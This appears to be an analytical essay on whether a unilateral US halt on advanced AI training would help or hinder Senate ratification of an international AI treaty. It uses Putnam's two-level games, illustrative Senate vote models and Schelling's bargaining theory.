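# Two-level games and the ratification of an AI treaty after a unilateral halt

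## Domestic approval of treaties and what an early AI halt would be

For most treaties, governments first agree on a text with one another, and then each must win approval for it at home, often from a legislature. Some researchers want a treaty that would stop the development of the most advanced AI systems until someone knows how to build them safely. Governments could negotiate that treaty first and stop afterwards. Or one country, most plausibly the United States because its companies lead the field, could stop first under its own law and ask its legislature to approve a treaty later. Stopping first might help the treaty win approval, because people already burdened by a halt have good reason to want rivals to accept the same burden. It might also hurt, because the companies and officials who lost out from the halt would already be organised when the treaty debate began. No country has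 enacted such a halt and no AI treaty is before any legislature, so any prediction about the vote has to rest on argument or on analogy with other treaties.

### The two-level game

The usual starting point for such questions is *Diplomacy and domestic politics* by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in which he pictured a national leader playing at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one table. Legislators, government agencies and interest groups sit at the other, and they can remove the leader from office. Putnam called the bargaining between governments Level I, the domestic debate over whether to accept the result Level II, and the combination a two-level game.

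In practice the two levels overlap. Negotiators consult their own side before they start, and if they expect rejection at home they may abandon the talks without any vote. Putnam's example is the arms-for-hostages deal between the American and Iranian governments. Both seem to have wanted it, but it collapsed as soon as the public learned of it.

Putnam used "ratification" broadly, for any decision at Level II, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can take effect. This includes a Senate vote, and also the cooperation of labour unions in a debtor country whose government has promised austerity to the International Monetary Fund. Ratification does not have to be democratic: the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and China today has its own approval procedure.

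The win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote must be yes-or-no because both countries have to approve the same text, and a change by either one reopens the talks. Voters at Level II therefore compare the deal with what they expect to happen if it fails, not with a better deal they might have written themselves. Putnam calls this expected outcome "no-agreement"; a plainer word is "fallback."

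Suppose a union's members would vote for any raise of 3 per cent or more, and the company's directors would approve any raise up to 5 per cent. Every deal from 3 to 5 per cent lies in both win-sets, and the fallback is a strike. Putnam remarks that workers from two-earner households should be readier to strike than sole breadwinners. If every household gained a second income, the members might hold out for 6 per cent, in which case the win-sets would no longer overlap and no deal would be possible. Only the fallback would have changed, since the workers would want money as much as before. A domestic AI halt would also change the fallback for a treaty vote, though not obviously in the same direction.

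Suppose the union's leader agrees to 4 per cent and the members vote it down. Putnam called this involuntary defection, in which a negotiator breaks a promise because approval at home failed. Voluntary defection is cheating by a government that could have kept its word. Involuntary defection occurred in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule that protected some domestic producers, and Congress refused to go along. The smaller a country's win-set, the greater this risk, and Putnam thought the risk under the American system made foreign governments warier of dealing with Washington.

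### What legislators would be voting on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to be catastrophic, has drafted a fairly detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pact that would start with the United States and China and then add other states. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

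The draft's central limit is on training, the process that produces an AI model, and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. These limits are low compared with current practice. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 or so models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using today's AI applications, but a signatory would give up training at a scale that is already routine.

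Limits on computation would be hard to enforce unless inspectors could find the chips, so states would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and inspectors would monitor compliance partly through interviews with researchers and protected reports from whistleblowers. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, signatories could use sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan gives up the American technological lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and lacks the political will it would need.

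Provisions unrelated to training limits could also decide votes. In MIRI's version, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, acts by unanimous consent, which gives the United States a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits, but its council has 15 members and settles most matters by majority. A senator who guards American sovereignty might accept the first arrangement and reject the second, so one treaty could be inside the win-set and the other outside it, even though both stop the same training runs.

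### American routes to a binding agreement

The Constitution gives the president power to make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur" (U.S. Senate, *Advice and Consent*). If all 100 senators vote, 67 must approve, and 34 can block. The president, not the Senate, ratifies treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that senators vote on a resolution of ratification, and a successful vote empowers the president to proceed.

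Senators can also attach conditions to their consent. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress, describes reservations that limit what the United States takes on and understandings that fix how it reads a clause. The president must accept these conditions to ratify. If the Senate amends the text, the other countries have to consent, as Britain did after the Senate suspended an article of the Jay Treaty in 1795. The Senate thus has somewhat more options than the yes-or-no choice in Putnam's model. Senators uneasy about an AI treaty might try to require proof that inspections in China were working, for example, but too many such conditions would lead other countries to reject the treaty.

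A congressional-executive agreement goes through both houses like an ordinary law. It needs a simple majority in each, although most bills also need 60 senators to end debate unless Congress has set up a special procedure, as it did for trade deals in 1974. Congress can authorise the agreement in advance or approve it after the president signs it. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was a congressional-executive agreement.

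It is unclear whether an AI treaty could be approved by majorities in both houses of Congress instead of two-thirds of the Senate. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on the constitutionality of agreements approved this way, and legal scholars disagree about how far they reach. Mulligan cites John Yoo's argument that arms control must be handled by treaty but international commerce doesn't have to be, and cites others who regard the two-house route as a complete alternative to the Senate vote. In MIRI's draft, the rules on chip sales look like commerce, while inspections by a rival power and a right to attack secret facilities look much more like arms control. A president with 55 friendly senators would have a motive to call the agreement commerce, and opponents could object that it is arms control.

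Presidents can also conclude a sole executive agreement, without a vote, where their own constitutional powers cover the subject. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War is an example. The Supreme Court has accepted such agreements for settling financial claims with foreign states. Where Congress objects and the president's authority is unclear, Mulligan points to a test from the 1952 case in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president who defies Congress acts with his power at its "lowest ebb". It is hard to see how a president could use this route to ban private companies' training runs unless a statute already allowed it, though presidents have joined a few agreements on the ground that domestic law already sufficed.

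Even a treaty that wins 67 Senate votes may need further legislation. Many treaty provisions are not "self-executing", which means they bind the United States towards other countries but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. A ban on training runs, with inspectors and penalties, would almost certainly need such a law, so the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, would probably have a say. Passing that law would be part of ratification in Putnam's broad sense.

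An agreement that is harder to ratify is not always harder to leave. Mulligan finds it generally accepted that a president may end a sole executive agreement alone. That principle covers the Paris climate agreement, which President Obama joined by himself in 2016, as *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* points out. For a congressional-executive agreement, much depends on the statute behind it. The law that took the United States into the World Health Organization, for instance, requires a year's notice. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2018 that President Trump could leave NAFTA without asking Congress because the statute did not forbid it, but he negotiated a replacement instead and no court ruled on the claim.

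The Constitution has no provision for leaving treaties. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in 1979, and four justices thought that the elected branches should settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the president and Congress have since hardened their positions. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers claimed that only the president has the power to withdraw. In 2023 Congress passed the first law of its kind, which bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, a treaty the Senate had approved. The basis was a presidential memorandum that also covered 65 other international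 bodies, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, it is unresolved whether a president may do this alone and whether a later one could rejoin alone.

An AI treaty would be less permanent than the difficulty of winning a two-thirds Senate vote suggests. Congress could copy the clause restricting withdrawal from NATO into the law that carries out the treaty, though nobody knows whether a court would enforce it. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, from the American Society of International Law, also explains that a later act of Congress can override a treaty in domestic law and leave the country in breach of it internationally.

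Foreign partners would look to the treaty's exit terms. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members may make sure that the departing state cannot build superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could restart before an outsider overtook them. A shorter notice period probably makes a treaty easier to ratify, because senators would be committing to less, but the promise would be worth less to Beijing.

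### Forms of a domestic halt

An early domestic halt here means a legally binding stop on advanced AI development that one state imposes on itself before any treaty exists. Bills that would limit AI are pending in Congress, but nothing of this kind has become law. A halt could take several legal forms, which differ most in how easy they are to undo.

The most durable form of halt is a statute that forbids training runs above a set amount of computing power, much like the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft. Only a later act of Congress can repeal a statute, which takes majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A new president who disliked the halt could enforce it weakly but could not cancel it. Congress might build in weaknesses from the start, such as an expiry date or a waiver for military work.

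A fixed limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a training run at the legal limit two years after enactment would produce a model as capable as one that required nine times the limit at enactment. MIRI's draft treaty lets a technical body tighten the thresholds as this happens. A statute would need to give an agency similar powers, or Congress would have to keep passing new laws.

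The president could issue an emergency order within days, but it would be easy to undo. The next president could revoke it with a signature. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 only required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Courts could also strike the order down, as they did in the steel case with Truman's wartime emergency order, which had no statute behind it.

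An agency might instead suspend particular models, if Congress had given it the power to stop a company from training or releasing a named system. The suspension could end when the company met the agency's conditions or when a court struck it down. Other developers would carry on, so a suspension is a halt only if it covers every company near the frontier.

The legal form of the halt determines what a senator should expect if the Senate rejects a later treaty. If a statute imposed the halt, the United States remains stopped by itself until both houses and the president, or a veto-proof Congress, agree to lift it. If an emergency order imposed it, whoever is president decides whether it continues. Halting alone could quickly become uncomfortable, because Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after about six months of a lone American pause, and Finke estimates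 the American lead at around seven months.

A company's voluntary pause, however sincere, differs from a legal halt because it binds only that company, and its executives can end it whenever they like. Competitors can keep training models. If the Senate voted down a treaty, the company could resume training the next day without any law being repealed.

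## How a halt changes which treaties legislators would accept

A halt helps or hurts a later treaty depending on how it changes the American win-set. Putnam traced the size of a win-set to the preferences and coalitions of domestic groups, the institutions through which they approve an agreement, and the strategies of the negotiators. A halt mainly changes preferences. Institutions and strategies then determine how many votes that change gains or loses for a treaty.

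### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam's main rule about preferences is that the less people lose if a deal fails, the smaller the win-set, because they can be choosier about the deal. He expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements than small, open economies, and to bargain harder over the ones they do make, because most of their citizens lose little when a deal fails. An AI treaty proposed today would face the same problem. If it failed, American companies would keep training models, and a senator who believes those companies are ahead would have little reason to regret the failure.

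The voting rule is the institution that matters most here, because a two-thirds requirement almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority would. Party discipline enlarges the win-set, since a leader whose party votes as he asks can get a wider range of agreements ratified. But discipline helps a president only so much in the Senate, where his party rarely holds 67 seats.

Negotiators can also widen their own win-set with side payments, which are given to a legislator or group in return for support. President Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators during the fight over the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argued that the effect of such offers depends on whether they win over undecided legislators, and hardly at all on their total value. Money for towns that lose data centres would therefore win more votes if the towns were in the states of undecided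 senators. A popular leader can also draw on some general goodwill to win support. But Putnam warned that a leader who rallies the public behind a firm position may be unable to persuade it to accept a compromise later. A president who passed a halt by telling voters that no further training was safe would have trouble winning their support for a treaty that permits some.

### Two kinds of disagreement at home

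In some negotiations, everyone at home wants more of the same thing. In arms talks, for example, few Americans would complain that a deal cut too many of the other side's missiles. They disagree about how far to push at the risk of the talks collapsing, and the more the negotiator wins abroad, the better the odds of approval. In other negotiations, domestic groups want opposite things. Some American opponents of the 1919 Versailles Treaty wanted gentler terms for the losing side and others wanted tougher ones, so a change in either direction would have gained some votes and lost others.

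Putnam argued that the second kind of division can help a negotiator. Suppose 45 per cent of voters prefer agreement A, then no agreement, then agreement B. Another 45 per cent prefer B, then no agreement, then A, and the last 10 per cent prefer B, then A, then no agreement. In a yes-or-no vote, either agreement would pass with 55 per cent, because the last group would vote for both. Now suppose 90 per cent rank A first and B below no agreement, while the other 10 per cent keep their ranking. A would pass unanimously but B would get only 10 per cent, so the more united country could ratify only one of the two agreements.

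Putnam's example depends on majority rule. With a two-thirds requirement, the divided country could ratify neither A nor B, since each has only 55 per cent support, while the united country could still ratify A. Domestic division therefore helps a treaty that needs 67 senators much less than the example suggests. It could still help an agreement that needed only ordinary majorities in both houses.

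An AI treaty would produce both kinds of disagreement. Nearly every senator would like more inspection of Chinese data centres and less of American ones. But senators would disagree with one another about the ceiling for training runs. Some would think 10²⁴ FLOP far too strict, and others would think any such ceiling too loose.

### Three effects of a halt

Without a halt, rejecting the treaty would let the race continue, but with a halt written into statute, rejection may keep American companies idle while Chinese ones carry on. A senator who dislikes the treaty mainly because it restrains American companies should find that outcome worse than the treaty, which would restrain Chinese companies too. The halt has the opposite effect on a senator who mainly wanted American companies to stop. That senator already has the halt and can vote no over inspections or sovereignty without losing it.

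A halt would also change the groups that lobby senators. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy, once adopted, changes groups' interests and organisation, and so later politics. Pierson (1993) reviewed the early research in *When Effect Becomes Cause* and described how policies do this by giving groups resources and incentives and by shaping how people understand an issue. In a standard example, after Congress made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, veterans organised to demand still better ones. In Sweden, the government let trade unions administer unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join a union.

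An AI halt seems unlikely to create a group of recipients who defend it, as a pension does, because its benefit is a disaster that does not happen, spread over everyone. The groups most likely to want a treaty because of a halt are the halted companies, which would like their foreign competitors to stop as well. They would probably prefer repeal, but would lobby for whichever looked easier to get.

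Pierson also pointed out that new policies can lead their opponents to organise. He drew on the political scientist David Vogel's account of American business in the 1970s, when regulatory laws applied across many industries at once. Executives became more aware of their common interests and formed or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the United States Chamber of Commerce. A halt limited to the few companies at the frontier would give fewer firms a grievance than a low ceiling like MIRI's, which could also restrict universities, chip makers and smaller developers. Pierson also noted that regulators often depend on the regulated industry for information and skilled staff, which gives the industry influence. Officials enforcing an AI halt would need people who understand training runs, and most of those people work for the companies.

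Policy feedback becomes a backlash when the groups a policy harms organise to repeal it or block its extension. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, argued that researchers had focused too much on the self-reinforcing programmes of the post-war years and paid too little attention to self-undermining ones. Nobody tried to repeal Medicare, the health programme for the elderly, but the Affordable Care Act of 2010 faced ten years of attack. He counted 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash." Three of the five years with the most such articles were 2016, 2017 and 2019, and the subject had spread from civil rights to health, trade and immigration. The count partly reflects how fashionable the word was, so it is weak evidence of how much more common backlash has become.

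Patashnik's account of what causes backlash is more useful here. Groups need a motive, such as concentrated costs or a threat to people's standing, and the means to act, such as influential allies or a split among political leaders. *Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) adds policies that overreach to the list of triggers. A halt would impose very large losses on a few rich companies with plenty of allies, so both motive and means seem likely to be present. Patashnik also stresses that not every threatened group reacts and that backlash often fails to undo a law. That should not reassure supporters of a treaty much, because blocking a treaty takes only 34 senators, far fewer votes than repealing a statutory halt. A backlash too weak to end the halt could still block the treaty and leave the United States halted alone.

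A halt would also bring in people who had been ignoring AI policy. Putnam called this politicisation, and he thought it usually shrinks the win-set, because the newly active groups tend to worry less about the talks failing. He thought it had reduced both sides' room to manoeuvre over the Panama Canal. President Wilson hoped for the opposite effect in 1919, when he toured the country by train to win public support for the Versailles Treaty, but the attempt failed. A halt would affect people through jobs, share prices and products that stopped improving, so it would politicise AI more than a negotiation among diplomats would. Whether the newcomers would support or oppose a treaty is an empirical question that theory can't settle.

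### An invented Senate vote

A made-up Senate illustrates how these effects combine. There are three possible outcomes: a treaty that binds both the United States and China (T), a halt by the United States alone (U), and an unrestricted race (R). The 100 senators fall into five groups.

| Senators | Name for the group | Ranking, best first | Vote on T if rejection means R | Vote on T if rejection means U |
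| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | Safety senators | T, U, R | yes | yes |
| 15 | Both-or-neither senators | T, R, U | yes | yes |
| 20 | Reluctant racers | R, T, U | no | yes |
| 10 | Go-it-alone senators | U, T, R | yes | no |
| 20 | Treaty opponents | R, U, T | no | no |
| 100 | Votes for the treaty | | 60 | 70 |

If rejection means a return to the race, the treaty gets 60 votes, seven short of two-thirds. If rejection means a lone halt, it gets 70 and passes. The treaty's text and each senator's ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases. When the alternative is a lone halt, the treaty gains the votes of the 20 reluctant racers, who prefer racing to the treaty but prefer the treaty to halting alone. It loses the votes of the 10 go-it-alone senators, who prefer halting alone to the treaty.

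That margin is only three votes, though. Suppose the halt also provokes a backlash in which companies in a few states persuade four of the reluctant racers to rank the treaty last. The total falls to 66, one vote short of the 67 needed, and the treaty fails even though the changed fallback gained 10 votes and the backlash lost only four.

In a straight choice between R and U, 55 senators in this Senate prefer the race: the both-or-neither senators, the reluctant racers and the treaty opponents. That majority might not be enough to repeal a halt, because a repeal bill would normally need 60 votes to end debate, as well as the support of the House and the president. But a change of party control could supply the missing support. Only 45 senators prefer the halt to the race, so the Senate would pass a halt only if the both-or-neither senators joined them, and they would do so only if they expected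 a treaty to follow. If they were sure of it, the halt would have 60 supporters, exactly enough to end debate.

### The chance that the halt survives

Since 55 senators would like to repeal the halt, nobody voting on the treaty could be certain what would follow a rejection. Let p be the probability that the halt survives a rejected treaty. The fallback is then a lone halt with probability p and a race with probability 1 − p.

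If each reluctant racer values the race at 1, the treaty at 0.6 and a lone halt at 0, the gamble is worth 1 − p to them, and they prefer the treaty whenever p is above 0.4. If each go-it-alone senator values a lone halt at 1, the treaty at 0.5 and the race at 0, the gamble is worth p to them, and they vote for the treaty whenever p is below 0.5. The 50 safety and both-or-neither senators always vote yes because they like the treaty best, and the 20 treaty opponents always vote no.

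When p is below 0.4, the treaty gets 60 votes, made up of the 50 certain votes and the 10 go-it-alone senators. Between 0.4 and 0.5 it wins both contested groups and gets 80. Above 0.5 it loses the go-it-alone senators and gets 70. Support peaks in the middle range because senators who like the halt worry that it might end, while those who dislike it worry that it might last. In that range the treaty could lose 13 senators to a backlash and still pass, compared with three when the halt looks permanent.

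That middle range does not always exist. If the reluctant racers valued the treaty at only 0.3, they would need p above 0.7 before they voted for it, while the go-it-alone senators would still abandon it at 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.7 both groups would vote no, each hoping for the outcome it prefers, and the treaty would get only 50 votes. The range exists only if the two groups' values for the treaty add up to more than 1, which in plain terms means that both regard it as a decent second best. Otherwise, a halt that might not last could be worse for ratification than no halt.

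### Where the model could mislead

Legislators may not base their votes on what would happen without the treaty. A senator might vote no to please party activists or to avoid blame for the treaty's later effects. Others might reject one treaty to get a better one. Putnam noted that this can be rational if the other side would clearly accept a less favorable deal, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge may have been doing it in 1919. A halt makes this tactic less attractive to senators who fear falling behind, because American companies would remain under the halt during the second round of talks.

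The president can also block ratification. Putnam cited evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also have accepted. Wilson refused the reservations, and the Senate rejected the treaty. T can pass the invented Senate only if a president is willing to submit it, and that might not be the president who signed the halt.

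The model also assumes that legislators' rankings stay fixed during negotiations, which can take years. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay sceptical of treaties made before a crisis, Leicht pointed to the European Union's AI Act. It began as a technical law on a marginal issue, but once AI became prominent, senior politicians took over and reopened compromises that officials had settled. Similarly, senators who voted for a halt because of cyberattacks might be thinking about jobs by the time a treaty reached them.

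The largest gap in the model is that it takes China's offer for granted. Putnam's rule that a side with a better fallback accepts fewer agreements applies to Beijing too, and an American halt improves China's fallback from a race against the leading country to a race in which that country has stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value an American halt without their own at 1, the treaty at 0.7 and a two-sided race at 0. They would sign only if they thought the halt had less than a 0.7 chance of surviving their refusal. The Senate in the invented example ratifies only when p is above 0.4. A treaty would then need a halt that Americans consider fairly durable and Chinese leaders consider less so, or at least one in the narrow range that satisfies both. If Chinese leaders feared their own unrestricted development as much as America's, they would rank the treaty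 above a lone American halt and the problem would disappear. Whether they have that preference is the main uncertainty, and it can't be learned from the American debate.

### The argument that going first backfires

Economists and policy analysts raised this objection to unilateral restraint long before AI. By Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter's figures, the American ban on non-essential aerosols containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, cut the American share of world emissions from about 50 per cent to roughly 20. They argued that the ban had given other countries a "free ride" and may have seriously weakened the American position in later talks, because the United States had already conceded much of what it had to offer. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, modelled a country that cuts pollution on its own and found that world pollution at best falls by less than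 that country's cut, and at worst rises.

With AI the objection is stronger, because a lead can disappear. A lone halt of a year might use up the entire estimated American lead, and the race would then be closer when developers most needed time for safety work. Researchers and training runs might also move to countries without a halt. Chips would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so if Congress repealed the halt, American companies could train much larger models almost at once. The jump in ability might then be sharper than if they had never stopped. Lawfare reports Vice President Vance's concern that Americans who paused for safety could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Because of that fear, the both-or-neither senators and the reluctant racers rank a lone halt last.

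Some critics doubt that a treaty would be worth having even if China signed it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argued that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. A senator who accepted this argument would value T not much above U, whatever the text promised. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported for Euronews that China had spent the year closing the gap and building a rival governance body. This suggests that China was not waiting to copy an American halt, but it doesn't show how China would respond to one, since no halt has taken place.

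Many supporters of a pause would concede much of this. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter wants a negotiated pause on both sides and agrees that a lone one would not work, while his opponent keeps attacking a lone one. The satire is fair to that part of the movement, but others do want countries to stop without waiting for each other, and they offer several arguments. Chinese developers partly follow American ones by studying their models and using smuggled American chips, so an American halt would slow them as well. A rival government that feels less pressure might also choose to slow down. And a halt that requires sacrifice is evidence that the government really believes the danger is serious, which could persuade others in a way that speeches do not. Hoel's pessimistic result need not hold where other countries are unsure how great the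 harm is and learn something from the first country's sacrifice.

These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. A follower that loses its source of models and chips slows down, but it still gains on a leader that has stopped. A halt's value as evidence depends on how Chinese leaders interpret it, and they might attribute it to American domestic politics.

Leicht thinks the United States has no reason to seek an AI treaty because it needs little from other countries and could regulate AI at home if Americans wanted to. A unilateral halt would change that. Once American companies had stopped, the government would badly need Chinese companies to stop too. Opponents of a lone halt can accept this and still think the halt is a bad bet, because the outcome if talks fail matters as much as the improved chance that they succeed.

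Suppose someone values the treaty at 1, the race at 0.5 and a lone halt at 0. Suppose also that a treaty has a 10 per cent chance without a halt, and that a halt would continue even if no treaty followed. Not halting is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Halting is worth the chance of a treaty after a halt, so this person would favour a halt only if it raised that chance from 10 per cent to more than 55 per cent. Someone who thought a lone halt only slightly worse than the race would need a much smaller increase. The numbers are again invented, but the both-or-neither senators, whose votes the halt needs, would be making roughly this calculation.

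### Expiry dates and reciprocity clauses

A statute can make failure of the treaty less damaging by setting an expiry date, which ends the halt automatically unless Congress renews it. The 45 senators who prefer the halt then have to find the votes to renew it, whereas without an expiry date the 55 who prefer the race have to find the votes to repeal it. The same Senate would probably keep a permanent halt and let an expiring one lapse. An expiry date therefore lowers p, and the closer it is to the treaty vote, the more it lowers p. If the halt were due to end a month after the vote, the reluctant racers could reject the treaty and wait a month. If it had four years to run, rejecting the treaty would mean four years of idleness, which should seem to them much like a permanent halt.

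A short halt also gives China less to gain from stalling, though China could still use the whole period to catch up before negotiating seriously. A fixed end date gives opponents at home a deadline to organise around.

A reciprocity clause makes the halt depend on what other countries do. It might end the halt if China had not accepted the same limits within a year, or if American intelligence found a Chinese training run above the ceiling. This could solve the problem that an expiry date leaves, because Congress could write the clause so that the halt ends if China refuses to sign but continues if China signs and the Senate votes no. Chinese leaders would then face a renewed race if they refused, while senators who rejected the treaty would leave the United States under a halt that did not bind China. In the invented example, China signs and the treaty gets 70 votes.

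The clause would also make the halt easier to pass. In the earlier calculation, a halt with no treaty was worth 0. If the halt ended when China refused, the outcome would be closer to the race, worth 0.5, minus whatever lead the United States had lost. The both-or-neither senators would then have far less to fear, and almost any improvement in the odds of a treaty would justify a short trial.

The clause could fail in several ways. Before a treaty there are no inspectors in Chinese data centres, so somebody in Washington would have to judge compliance from intelligence reports, and a president who wanted the halt to end could judge that China had cheated. A later Congress could also rewrite the clause, so senators might doubt that the halt would continue after they voted no. The clause might also look like an ultimatum in Beijing. Putnam thought foreign pressure often helps an agreement's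 domestic supporters, but he expected it to provoke resistance when it comes from a country that people regard as an adversary.

The scope of the clause would also matter. The bill promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece hostile to the bill. A halt that cut off exports would leave China less able to exploit American restraint, so Beijing would have more to lose by refusing a treaty. It would also give chip exporters a reason to join other companies in fighting the halt, and some of the senators they lobbied might be the reluctant racers whose votes a treaty would need.

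## Whether domestic opposition strengthens a negotiator

Sceptical senators are an obstacle for a president who wants a treaty, but they might also help him get better terms. He can tell the other government that a weak text would fail in the Senate, however much he would like to sign it. If this works for an AI treaty, some of the domestic opposition that a halt provokes would help American negotiators.

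### Schelling's claim

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), studied bargains in which both sides would prefer many different outcomes to no deal. Each side concedes only if it expects the other to hold firm, so a negotiator who visibly cannot concede has the advantage. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He repeated the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the version that Putnam quoted.

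In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says that $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, and he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller may be able to find the third person and offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet, since he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer's commitment therefore works only while the third person is hard to reach.

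Governments can bind themselves in similar ways. Schelling described an executive that negotiates within legal limits when everyone can see that Congress will not meet in time to change them. He also described officials who make public statements before talks to rouse opinion against any concession, and union leaders who expect a company to offer $1.60 but persuade their members that it can pay $2. All of these are hand-tying, as is pointing to a constraint that already exists.

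Schelling warned that both sides may be unsure how strong a commitment is, that the other side may make one of its own, and that a negotiator may end up demanding more than the other side can concede. He imagined two people who bargain by post and each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. Both are then stuck with incompatible prices, and there is no sale.

### How much constraint is too much

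Putnam used a diagram to show how domestic opposition can strengthen a negotiator, and the idea is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose every possible deal between countries X and Y has a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores better for Y. X can ratify anything from 0 to 60 and Y anything from 40 to 100, so the possible deals lie between 40 and 60. If Y's legislature now insists on at least 55, perhaps because ratification now requires a larger majority, only deals between 55 and 60 remain. Negotiators who split the difference would settle on 57.5 instead of 50. If the legislature insists on at least 65, no deal is possible, even though most of Y's legislators might have accepted 50.

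Britain and Argentina ended up with no terms on the Falkland Islands that both could accept at home. They reached several tentative agreements before the war of 1982, but one capital or the other rejected each one for domestic reasons.

In Putnam's diagram, both limits are known, but negotiators usually have to guess. Suppose Y's negotiators know only that X's limit is between 50 and 70, with every value equally likely. The two sides split whatever range exists, and Y values no deal the same as a deal at 40.

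| Least that Y's legislature will accept | Chance of a deal | Average deal, if there is one | Y's average gain over no deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100% | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 100% | 55 | 15 |
| 55 | 75% | 58.75 | 14 |
| 60 | 50% | 62.5 | 11 |
| 65 | 25% | 66.25 | 7 |

In this invented example, a stricter legislature helps Y until its demands reach 50, the lowest limit X might have. Beyond that point, stricter demands improve the deals Y does reach but cause more talks to fail. At 65, Y does worse than it would have with its original, undemanding legislature.

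### What the formal models found

Political scientists have tried to work out mathematically when Schelling was right. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about what each side knows and how much failure would hurt.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, distinguished cases where only the foreign government is unsure of a negotiator's domestic constraints from cases where the negotiator is unsure of them too. In the first case, the constraints may or may not improve his position, but they do not put ratification at risk, because he will not bring home a text that he knows his legislature would reject. In the second case, ratification can fail, but Iida found that he may still do better on average than an unconstrained negotiator, because the better terms can outweigh the failures. A president normally knows the Senate better than Beijing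 does. But a halt would change what happens if the Senate rejects a treaty and bring new groups into the debate, so he would know the Senate less well than usual.

Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when a negotiator would choose to give someone at home a veto. Mo found that when the foreign government is unsure what the negotiator wants, he will refuse a veto to anyone whose views are too far from his own. This rules out only people with extreme views, and he would give a veto to a surprisingly wide range of others. One reason is that granting the veto gives the foreign government information it would otherwise lack. An American president cannot choose whether the Senate has a veto over treaties, but he could promise that no text would go forward until a panel of sceptical senators had approved its inspection rules.

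Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, studied trade talks under divided government. They found that without elections, Schelling's claim that domestic opposition strengthens a negotiator held only when the legislature was not too hard to satisfy. When they added an election that left the executive unsure what the legislature would want, deeper division between the two branches made ratification more likely to fail and reduced the executive's influence over the foreign country. Congressional elections come every two years, so talks on an AI treaty could easily run past one.

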